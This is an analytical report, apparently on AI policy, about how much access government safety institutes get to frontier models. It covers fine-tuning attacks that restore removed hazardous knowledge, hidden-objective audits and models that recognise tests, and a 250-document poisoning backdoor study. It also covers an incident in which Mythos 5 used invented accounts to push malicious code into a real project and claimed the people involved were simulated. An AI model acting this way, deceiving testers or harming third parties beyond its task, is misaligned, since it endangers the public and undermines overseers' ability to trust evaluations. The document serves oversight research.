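Results for one of the removal methods, representation rerouting, show how misleading prompt-based tests can be. The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice biology test on which guessing would score about 25%. Representation rerouting reduced the score to 26%, and the best prompt attack raised it only to 28%. A tester with black-box access would conclude that the knowledge was gone, but the best tampering attack raised the score to 66%.

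Let b be the highest score that any prompt could get from a model. Nobody can try every prompt, so the best score that testers actually reach, p, is only a lower bound. If f is the score after fine-tuning, and f is at least as high as b, then

p ≤ b ≤ f.

The first inequality always holds. The second is empirical, but nobody can check it directly because b is unknown. Che and colleagues instead checked whether f was at least as high as the best p they could find. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat all five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models.

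They then used a private prompt attack from AISI that most of the team could not access. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. On the other five, AISI's prompts drew out more than fine-tuning did, so f is a cautious estimate of the worst case but not a guaranteed upper bound.

The fine-tuning needed little data or compute, using at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. For six of the eight removal methods, a single step restored more than 25 percentage points. Only one method, TAR, resisted most of the fine-tuning, but it had damaged the model's general abilities so badly that its resistance was of little use.

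Tampering results also modestly improved predictions of how well the best prompt attack would do. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77 when all four were other prompt attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering attacks. The gap between 28% and 66% is better evidence for Casper and colleagues' claim about stronger attacks.

All 65 models came from one small model, however, and larger ones may respond differently. For a closed model, the score after fine-tuning may overstate the danger from customers who can only write prompts. It better reflects what could happen if the weights leaked or the developer let customers fine-tune the model. *TamperBench* (2026) has since collected tampering attacks and defences in one toolkit, which makes it easier to repeat such comparisons on other models.

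### When black-box tools did better

People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so in 2025 researchers at Anthropic had AI agents audit the model from the hidden-objective game. Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 models in AuditBench, and their results are the hardest to reconcile with the case for white-box access.

The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours. One version flatters users, another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and a third criticises AI regulation whenever specific legislation comes up. For each behaviour, they trained some models on example conversations and others on synthetic documents that describe the behaviour. They then used either a weaker or a stronger form of training to stop the models from admitting to the behaviour. These combinations produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

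The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under audit, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool, for 896 runs per tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
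| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second AI model writing varied prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with the same help | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the auditor has begun, with the same help | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the help | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated testing tool | Black-box | 30.9% |
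| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped on some models and hurt on others. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing it, the five white-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with stronger training against confessing, the agent's success rate was three to four percentage points lower with the tools than with chat alone.

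Sheshadri and colleagues looked at why, and found that the tools often supplied good evidence that the agent failed to use. For example, one model cheats at impossible programming tasks by writing in the answers that the tests expect. The sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty often made them confess to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

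The agent made better use of the evidence when it investigated the model that criticises AI regulation. Using chat alone, it exposed one of the document-trained versions in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle (a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words). But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools, so activations were clearly informative but not necessary for exposing this model.

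The three best tools depend on control that a chat interface doesn't offer, such as removing the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's or choosing the first words of the model's answer. An ordinary customer account therefore isn't enough to use them. An institute would have to ask for this control, but that is a much smaller request than access to activations.

The black-box tools may also have done better partly because of how Sheshadri and colleagues made the models. A model trained on documents tends to reproduce their content when it continues raw text, and on those models the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool of either kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group is more like a frontier model with a real flaw.

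AuditBench also left out fine-tuning and access to the training data, which did best in AISI's game and were part of what the successful teams had in Anthropic's. So the comparison is evidence against searching for unknown flaws by reading activations, at least when a fairly weak AI agent does the reading, but it doesn't affect most of Casper and colleagues' argument. Their claim about fine-tuning is well supported, much more so than their claim about interpreting models.

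### When the model recognises the test

None of the behaviours in AuditBench depended on whether the model thought it was being tested. This is a serious omission because evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, undermines one of the main advantages of black-box access. The behaviour an auditor sees is a good guide to what users will get only if the model behaves the same way for both. Apollo Research (2026) describes the worst case, a model that can both deceive and recognise tests, and so appears benign until its release.

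AI models now commonly recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI says its newer models can often do so, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The share was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy, where a misleading result would matter most.

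AISI then tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AISI and Anthropic used different tests, so the two percentages don't show a trend.

When the model is test-aware in 96% of runs, scoring those runs separately no longer works, because only about 12 runs out of 300 would remain. If the model behaved well in all 12, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 22% at the 95% confidence level. Those 12 runs would also be unrepresentative, since something about them made the model less suspicious.

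The remedy also works only if the model's suspicion appears in the text. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview on LessWrong, reports that Mythos has shown test-aware behaviour with no trace in its chain of thought. A tester who sees only the outputs would wrongly classify such a run as one where the model did not suspect a test.

A model can notice that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic has used its access to activations to look for runs where noticing did change the model's behavior. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence links the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), 43% of transcripts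 scored that high for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

Black-box access can't supply this information, but cheema points out that the information still leaves open the main question of how awareness of being tested changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of that change. A model that suspects a test might choose a more honest answer, or it might act more recklessly because it thinks nothing is real.

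AISI has seen signs of recklessness in an earlier model, Mythos 5. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, the model tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by rebuilding the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

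In many cases the model attacked even in scenarios where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A model's stated belief that a situation is fake is therefore a weak reason to discount its bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

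Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested in this setting, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. One explanation is that newer models are better trained, and the other is that they are better at recognising tests. Both explanations predict the same outputs, so repeating the same test won't show which is right.

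Steering might show whether a model behaves well in a test because of better training or because it recognises the test. A researcher can suppress the model's internal representation of being tested, run the test again, and compare the result with a control that uses a random change instead. If misbehaviour rises much more than in the control, recognition of the test was probably holding it down. If misbehaviour stays low, better training is the more likely explanation, provided the steering removed the model's suspicion that it was being tested.

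In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then used steering to make it act during a test as it would in deployment. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested in 2025, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Part of its good behaviour therefore depended on recognising the test, which nobody could have established from its outputs alone.

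## What do the agreements with developers promise, and how firmly?

The American and British institutes can use methods like steering on a closed model only with the developer's consent. Both governments have put part of their arrangements with developers in writing. The British government has published a memorandum with Google DeepMind in full, while the American government has announced its agreements in short notices that omit most of the terms. None of these documents explicitly commits a developer to provide activations, gradients, weights, fine-tuning or checkpoints.

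### The American agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do, usually without legal force. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described both as not legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements set up a framework for the institute to receive access to "major new models" before and after public release.

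NIST didn't define "major model" or say how long before release the institute would get access to one. Either a customer account with a high query limit or a copy of the weights would count as access.

The agreements' purpose was broad enough to include alignment research, though NIST didn't mention such research by name. The institute and the companies would study how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks, and how to mitigate those risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

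In May 2026 the institute, by then renamed CAISI, made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Microsoft also entered a partnership with Britain's AISI that month. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the CAISI agreements as building on "previously announced partnerships", which the parties had renegotiated to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST didn't disclose which terms had changed or name the earlier partners, though it had announced partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024.

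The purpose of the agreements clearly changed between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 NIST wrote of exploratory research "across a range of risk areas". In 2026 it wrote of "targeted research", national security and the state of international competition in AI, and it left out the collaboration with Britain. A developer could more easily defend refusing a request for alignment research under the 2026 wording.

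The 2026 notice is a little more specific about the depth of access. In it, NIST reports that developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, but this statement doesn't oblige them to continue. If CAISI can only query these versions, it still has only black-box access.

Such versions are more useful for measuring dangerous capabilities than for studying alignment. A tester can see behaviour that a filter would have blocked. But if the developer made the version by training the model not to refuse, the training may have changed its other tendencies, so the findings may not hold for the model that customers use.

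The agreements also support testing in classified environments. This could deepen access, because a developer might allow work in a secure government facility that it would never allow over the internet. But classified testing would also restrict the research to people with security clearances and make the results harder to publish. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. Findings can therefore circulate within the government without reaching outside researchers. NIST didn't say whether CAISI needs a developer's approval to publish.

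NIST added that the parties had drafted the agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. That flexibility might let the parties deepen access without signing anything new, but it might equally let a developer offer less.

### The executive order and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which created a separate route for the government to access models before their release. The order directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government select together.

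The length of this period was disputed. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The 30-day maximum contains 20 to 22 weekdays, about the same as the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend as a minimum for evaluators. It is too short for most research projects, though a developer may allow longer access.

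A bigger obstacle for alignment research is that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models are covered. A model qualifies by being good at hacking, however well or badly it behaves, so one that often deceived its users but was mediocre at hacking wouldn't be covered. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the framework serves to test hacking capabilities.

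The order also gives CAISI no access of its own. Developers provide models to "the Federal Government", and the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are in charge of the framework. They have to consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through NIST. Even this consulting role was a late addition to the draft, according to BGR. CAISI might do some of the testing, but the order doesn't guarantee it.

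In return, the order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Limits on use could matter as much to a researcher as the depth of access. For example, a developer could let the government test a model's hacking skills but forbid it to collect activations for any other project. The order also bars interpreting this section of it as authority for mandatory licensing, so a developer can decline to take part.

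The details are in the framework, which the administration finished by its deadline of 1 August 2026 and kept secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The White House then previewed it to selected technology companies, mostly leaving out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for it to be published, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House still hadn't released it.

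Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. In September, the government sent it 132 pages with nearly everything of substance redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages revealed little beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions. The two sides then reached an agreement about further documents, but *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information) reported that the administration declined to produce the key ones. The public therefore knows the limits that the order sets, but not what a participating developer agrees to provide.

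Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking benchmark would help developers train their models to pass it or to score just below the threshold. But that doesn't justify the government withholding the terms on depth of access, duration and publication. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. Liu also notes that there are no published criteria for trusted partners. A foreign institute such as AISI therefore can't tell whether it could qualify.

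A later agreement with the White House added little to the institutes' access. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It focuses on independent audits and companies' internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The auditors may well get deep access, but auditing a company is different from a government institute doing its own research. The commitments are also only morally binding, so no court can enforce them.

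### Britain's memoranda with Google DeepMind

The British document is easier to judge because it is public. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), published on 11 December 2025, covers public services, scientific research and AI security. In the part on security, Google DeepMind promises to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" as part of joint research on AI safety, security and societal resilience.

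This is better for alignment research than the American wording because it links model access with research as well as testing, and because it lasts 36 months, long enough to study several generations of models.

But the memorandum doesn't define "priority technical access" or specify whom AISI has priority over. It also gives British scientists "priority access" to Google DeepMind's scientific tools, so only the word "technical" suggests that AISI will get more than a favoured user would. Technical access could mean access to activations, or just an early API key and an engineer who answers questions.

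The memorandum is also voluntary and not legally binding, and it has no notice period for withdrawal, so Google DeepMind could stop providing access at any time without breaching a contract. The memorandum leaves room for "existing or future binding agreements", so DSIT and the company may have firmer terms elsewhere, for example on confidentiality. The memorandum itself has no rule about who may publish AISI's findings.

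On the same day, AISI and Google DeepMind announced a second memorandum, specifically about research. The two organisations described it in different words. Google DeepMind's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) lists sharing access to "our proprietary models, data and ideas". UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists "shared access to data and ideas", with no mention of models.

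The difference in wording may be only a matter of drafting. AISI presented the research memorandum as building on the model testing the two already did and as part of DSIT's wider partnership, so access to models may have been taken for granted. It would be odd for a developer to advertise more access than it had agreed to give. But even the more generous wording doesn't show how deep the access is, because every paying customer of Gemini, the company's main model, has access to a proprietary model.

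The planned research gives a better idea of what access AISI needed. Both organisations list chain-of-thought monitoring, which AISI explicitly connects with alignment. Such monitoring requires the full reasoning text but not activations. Both also list the economic effects of AI, which Isaac and Larter plan to study by simulating real-world tasks. Google DeepMind also lists a third subject, models that follow instructions correctly but still act against people's wellbeing. Researchers can do at least the basic work on all three subjects with good black-box access. Isaac and Larter say chain-of-thought monitoring complements interpretability research, but they don't include interpretability among the joint projects.

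The research memorandum is the only one of these arrangements with an announced plan to publish jointly. Outside researchers will benefit from seeing some of the results. But joint authors normally have to agree on a text, and neither organisation has announced what AISI may publish if Google DeepMind objects.

The table compares the public terms. "Not stated" means that the published text or announcement leaves the point out.

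| Arrangement | Models | Depth | Duration | Purpose | Publication | Binding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US with Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024 (since renegotiated) | "Major new models", before and after release | Not stated | Not stated | Research on evaluating and mitigating risks | Not stated | No |
| US with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Models before and after release | Not stated, but developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards | Not stated | National security testing and "targeted research" | Not stated | Not stated |
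| US voluntary framework, August 2026 | Models above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities | Secret | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Cybersecurity | Subject to nondisclosure terms, which are secret | No duty to take part |
| DSIT with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Frontier models" | "Priority technical access" | 36 months | Joint research on safety, security and societal resilience | Not stated | No |
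| AISI with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Proprietary models" in the company's announcement, none in AISI's | Not stated | Not stated | Chain-of-thought monitoring, economic effects and, in the company's announcement, wellbeing | Joint publications | Not stated |

An institute may get more than these terms suggest, since a cooperative developer can go well beyond a vague promise. The terms matter most when a developer no longer wants to cooperate or comes under pressure to stop.

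### How Washington interrupted Britain's access

Developers came under that kind of pressure twice in 2026. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that the order followed a disagreement over a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic cut off all its customers because separating foreigners from Americans would have been difficult.

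As worded, the order also covered AISI's British staff. The government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered US officials more early access, according to a summary in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without submitting it to AISI for testing. ITPro reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of a model's pre-release evaluations. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American developers. The Cabinet Office replied publicly that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

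On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior administration official said that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official added that the companies were American and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gave the same security reason.

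This argument makes some sense, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws would be dangerous in an attacker's hands, and the government can reduce the danger by fixing flaws in its own systems first. But Anthropic had already given Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations. Keeping it from AISI, an allied testing body, reduced the risk only if AISI was likely to leak or misuse it, and the official did not claim that it was.

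The claim about existing policy is also hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra, unless US agencies had already finished with that model. The White House's preferred order of access does match the June executive order, under which the government gets a model before any trusted partner. The framework is secret, so outsiders can't check whether it also applies to foreign institutes.

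The developers said much less. In its announcement of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the model was available only to certain US organisations, and that the company was coordinating with the government to expand access to domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

Anthropic had good reasons to comply with the request. Three months earlier, the government had shut foreign users out of Anthropic's models, and it had designated the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over their military use. RUSI argues that a company in that position has little leverage to refuse "voluntary" access, and that giving the US government early access can help a developer win government contracts. Refusing AISI carried no comparable risk.

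On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* covers a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model after Mythos 5.1. This is good evidence that the institute again received Anthropic's models before release.

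The often-quoted 17 days run from the first report of the request to the report of its reversal. AISI had already gone without Mythos 5.1 for longer than that, since the model's launch 40 days before the reversal. The reversal only allowed developers to share their models, and each still had to decide to do so.

Butcher lists Google DeepMind among the developers whose unreleased models AISI could test again, although Politico's report named only OpenAI and Anthropic. If the restriction covered Google DeepMind too, it interrupted the "priority technical access" less than ten months into a 36-month memorandum. The British government would have had no legal claim against the company.

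A binding contract might have helped in September, because a developer could have cited it when the White House made its request. It would have been much less useful in June, when Anthropic faced a legal order from its own government. A British statute on access could run into the same problem.

### Why an interruption does more harm to research than to a test

If the institute gets a model too late, its test can't influence the release, but it can still run the test afterwards and get the same measurement, provided the model hasn't changed. A research programme, however, can lose work that it can't simply do later.

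Suppose AISI finds little reward-seeking in the first version of a model and a lot in the third. If it never had access to the second, it can't tell which of the two updates caused the increase. It might get access to the second version later, but developers retire models and don't have to keep their checkpoints.

Losing access disrupts white-box work in other ways. A probe fitted to one model's activations generally won't work on the next model, because training has changed what the activations represent. The team therefore needs access to each new model to collect activations and refit the probe. If its fine-tuned copies are on the developer's servers, it loses the use of those too when access ends. An interruption mid-experiment can leave some variants trained and others not, and if the developer updates the model in the meantime, the team may have to start again.

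Longer projects are also more likely to run into an interruption in the first place. If the chance of one is p in any month, and the months are independent, then a project that needs n months of continuous access has a probability of

(1 − p)ⁿ

of finishing without one. With p = 5%, a one-month test has a 95% chance, a one-year project 54%, and a project as long as the Google DeepMind memorandum only 16%. The 5% is an invented figure, but the US government restricted foreign access to frontier models twice between June and September 2026.

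The September request probably did limited damage by itself. It concerned new models, so it gave AISI no reason to stop work on models it already had, and researchers can develop many methods on older models. The June order was more serious because it cut off models that people were already using.

Either kind of interruption can affect which projects an institute starts. A team that may lose access to a closed model at short notice has reason to prefer quick tests or research on open-weight models, even when a longer study of the closed model would answer a more important question.

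## How deep has the institutes' access gone in practice?

The agreements don't specify how deep the access goes, so the best evidence is the institutes' published projects. Developers have given AISI unreleased models, models with their safety filters switched off, and the full text of models' reasoning. None of the projects below shows a government institute reading the activations of a closed frontier model or receiving a detailed account of how a developer trained one.

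Most of this record is British. CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, and the EU AI Office has had the power to require access only since August. Confidentiality terms may also prevent an institute from describing all the access it received, so a published project shows only the minimum that a developer provided.

### Tests before and around release

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share access to them. They then tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and UK AISI published accounts of the tests in November and December 2024. Both tests mainly measured what the models could do, and black-box access is usually enough for that.

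By September 2025 UK AISI also had what it called "ongoing voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models. The companies gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. This access helps someone attacking a filter, who can target a particular component instead of guessing which one blocked a request. It is much less useful for alignment research, because a filter is usually a separate program around the model, and knowing how it works doesn't explain why the model tried to do what the filter blocked.

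AISI published its first substantial set of alignment tests in November 2025. The tests covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. AISI had under a week with Sonnet 4.5, at most a quarter of the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

The snapshot gave AISI an early look at Opus 4.5, but a snapshot can differ from the released model if the developer continues training after sharing it. Researchers also can't use a single snapshot to trace how a trait developed, as they did with the o3 checkpoints.

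UK AISI has improved its alignment tests from one generation of models to the next. In April 2026 it published a study of whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and described the study as an update of its method for recent frontier models. Sabotage is a concern because developers increasingly use models to help with this research. A model could deliberately leave out the one experiment likely to expose a flaw, or introduce a bug that makes a bad safety method look good.

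Black-box access is enough for such tests, though reading the full chain of thought helps tell sabotage from honest mistakes, since both can produce the same faulty code.

AISI has also tested some of the monitors that frontier companies use internally.

### The data-poisoning study

One of AISI's projects needed far more control over a model than any of these tests did. In October 2025, AISI published a study of data poisoning with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Data poisoning means planting documents in a model's training data so that the model learns a behaviour its developer doesn't want, such as a backdoor.

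The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and mixed a fixed number of poisoned documents into the training data. About 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size. The attack worked about as well on the largest models as on the smallest, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. An attacker therefore may not need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which is why UK AISI concluded that poisoning may be easier than people had believed.

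API access would not have been enough for this experiment, because the researchers had to choose the training data, train each model several times with different amounts of poisoned data, and compare the results. Measured by control over training, this is the deepest access in AISI's published record.

But the researchers made these models for the experiment, so they didn't need access to a commercial model, and Anthropic didn't have to show anyone Claude's weights or training data. AISI's Alexandra Souly is the paper's first author, so the institute clearly did a substantial part of the research. AISI's announcement credits the three organisations jointly and doesn't specify how they divided the training work.

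Who did that work affects the project's cost more than the question of access. If Anthropic trained the models, AISI could have helped design the attack and analyse the results without any access to Claude. If AISI trained them, it needed computing power and skilled staff, but no developer's permission. Either way, the study is good evidence that a developer and an institute can work together on training, but it does little to show that the institute can examine how a frontier model is trained.

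The arrangement appeals to both sides because the developer can contribute expertise without giving away secrets. Its weakness is that the largest model in the study was far smaller than a frontier model. Poisoning seems to have worked similarly across the model sizes the researchers tried, but other traits may appear only in much more capable models or after long reinforcement learning.

### The Mythos 5 incident

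AISI's most revealing project began with an accident in July 2026, while it was testing the hacking skills of seven models on two simulated networks. Each model had to find a protected piece of data. AISI gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it can switch off the classifiers because it is a trusted testing partner.

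In 10 of the 122 runs, a model acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. A member of the public grew suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment, and the maintainer refused it. The model also left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

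UK AISI found out on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute ended every run within an hour and found no evidence of real-world harm. Nobody had been watching the runs as they happened, which the institute acknowledged was a failure.

Mistakes in the tasks contributed to the failures. In some runs, the instructions prohibited use of the network needed for the intended solution. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with such instructions. But some runs also went wrong when the model had everything it needed for the intended solution, so the faulty instructions can't fully explain the failures.

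### What the investigators could inspect

AISI had run the tests on its own systems, so it already held the transcripts, which record what the models wrote and did. Anthropic wanted them too. Järviniemi and colleagues, who investigated the incident for AISI, report that the two organisations agreed to let a few researchers on each side read the full transcripts and a larger group read versions without sensitive details. An institute that had asked the developer to run the tests would have needed permission to see the main evidence.

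AISI still depended on developers for the models themselves. It had the full chain of thought for every model it analysed and could run all of them without cyber classifiers. This access was enough to investigate how Mythos 5 responded to evidence that its target was real.

When the record of an agent's task grows too long for the model to take in at once, the model writes a summary and continues from that. The investigators took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the model was on the real internet.

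In some runs they let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another model simulated the results of its actions, so that nothing reached the internet. In others they asked the model being tested directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task. They ran 25 samples at each of nine levels, from zero to 16 clarifications.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every sample. When the team added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. The clarifications changed the model's answers about the attack but not its conduct, so ignorance is a poor explanation for why it continued.

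This experiment needed no access to the model's internals. The team changed the text the model received and observed the effect, which is a sound way to test what role a piece of information plays. Five of the six other models in the main comparison showed a similar gap between their answers and their conduct. But when the team asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

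The investigators also examined the reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 that they considered clearly invalid. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers use such assistants. Another was that the date was 2026, which Mythos 5 took as a sign of an artificial environment even though Anthropic had deployed the model in June 2026.

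Every invalid reason supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than any other model in the comparison. Less capable Anthropic models gave fewer, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the errors well. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 used a form of motivated reasoning, reaching conclusions that let it finish the task acceptably instead of weighing the evidence.

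The team built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models on them to see how common the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a third party outside the task.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
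| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested an attack without trying to deliver it, and Opus 5.5 never did. In their chains of thought about why to stop, Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned about practical obstacles, so it might well attack more often if those obstacles were smaller.

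The low score for Opus 4.8 needs similar caution because its reasoning was so long that 153 of its 200 runs hit the limit on how much text the model could handle. It might have gone further with a higher limit.

*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its launch. The model is still in the table, so AISI had received it, with its full reasoning, by the time it published the investigation on 23 October.

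### What they had to leave open

The investigators wrote that reading the chain of thought was crucial to understanding the incident. It was also a weak point in their evidence, because the chain of thought and the answers to questions both came from the models under investigation, and the team had no clear way to verify either.

If Mythos 5 writes that the maintainer is simulated, the text alone can't show whether the model is mistaken or internally represents the maintainer as a real person. With access to activations, researchers could fit a probe on situations where the model clearly treats people as real or as simulated, then apply it to the runs where the model attacked. If the probe indicated a real person while the text described a simulated one, the case for motivated reasoning would be much stronger. The researchers would still have to show that the probe detected what they thought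 it did, which was the problem with the probes in AISI's sandbagging game.

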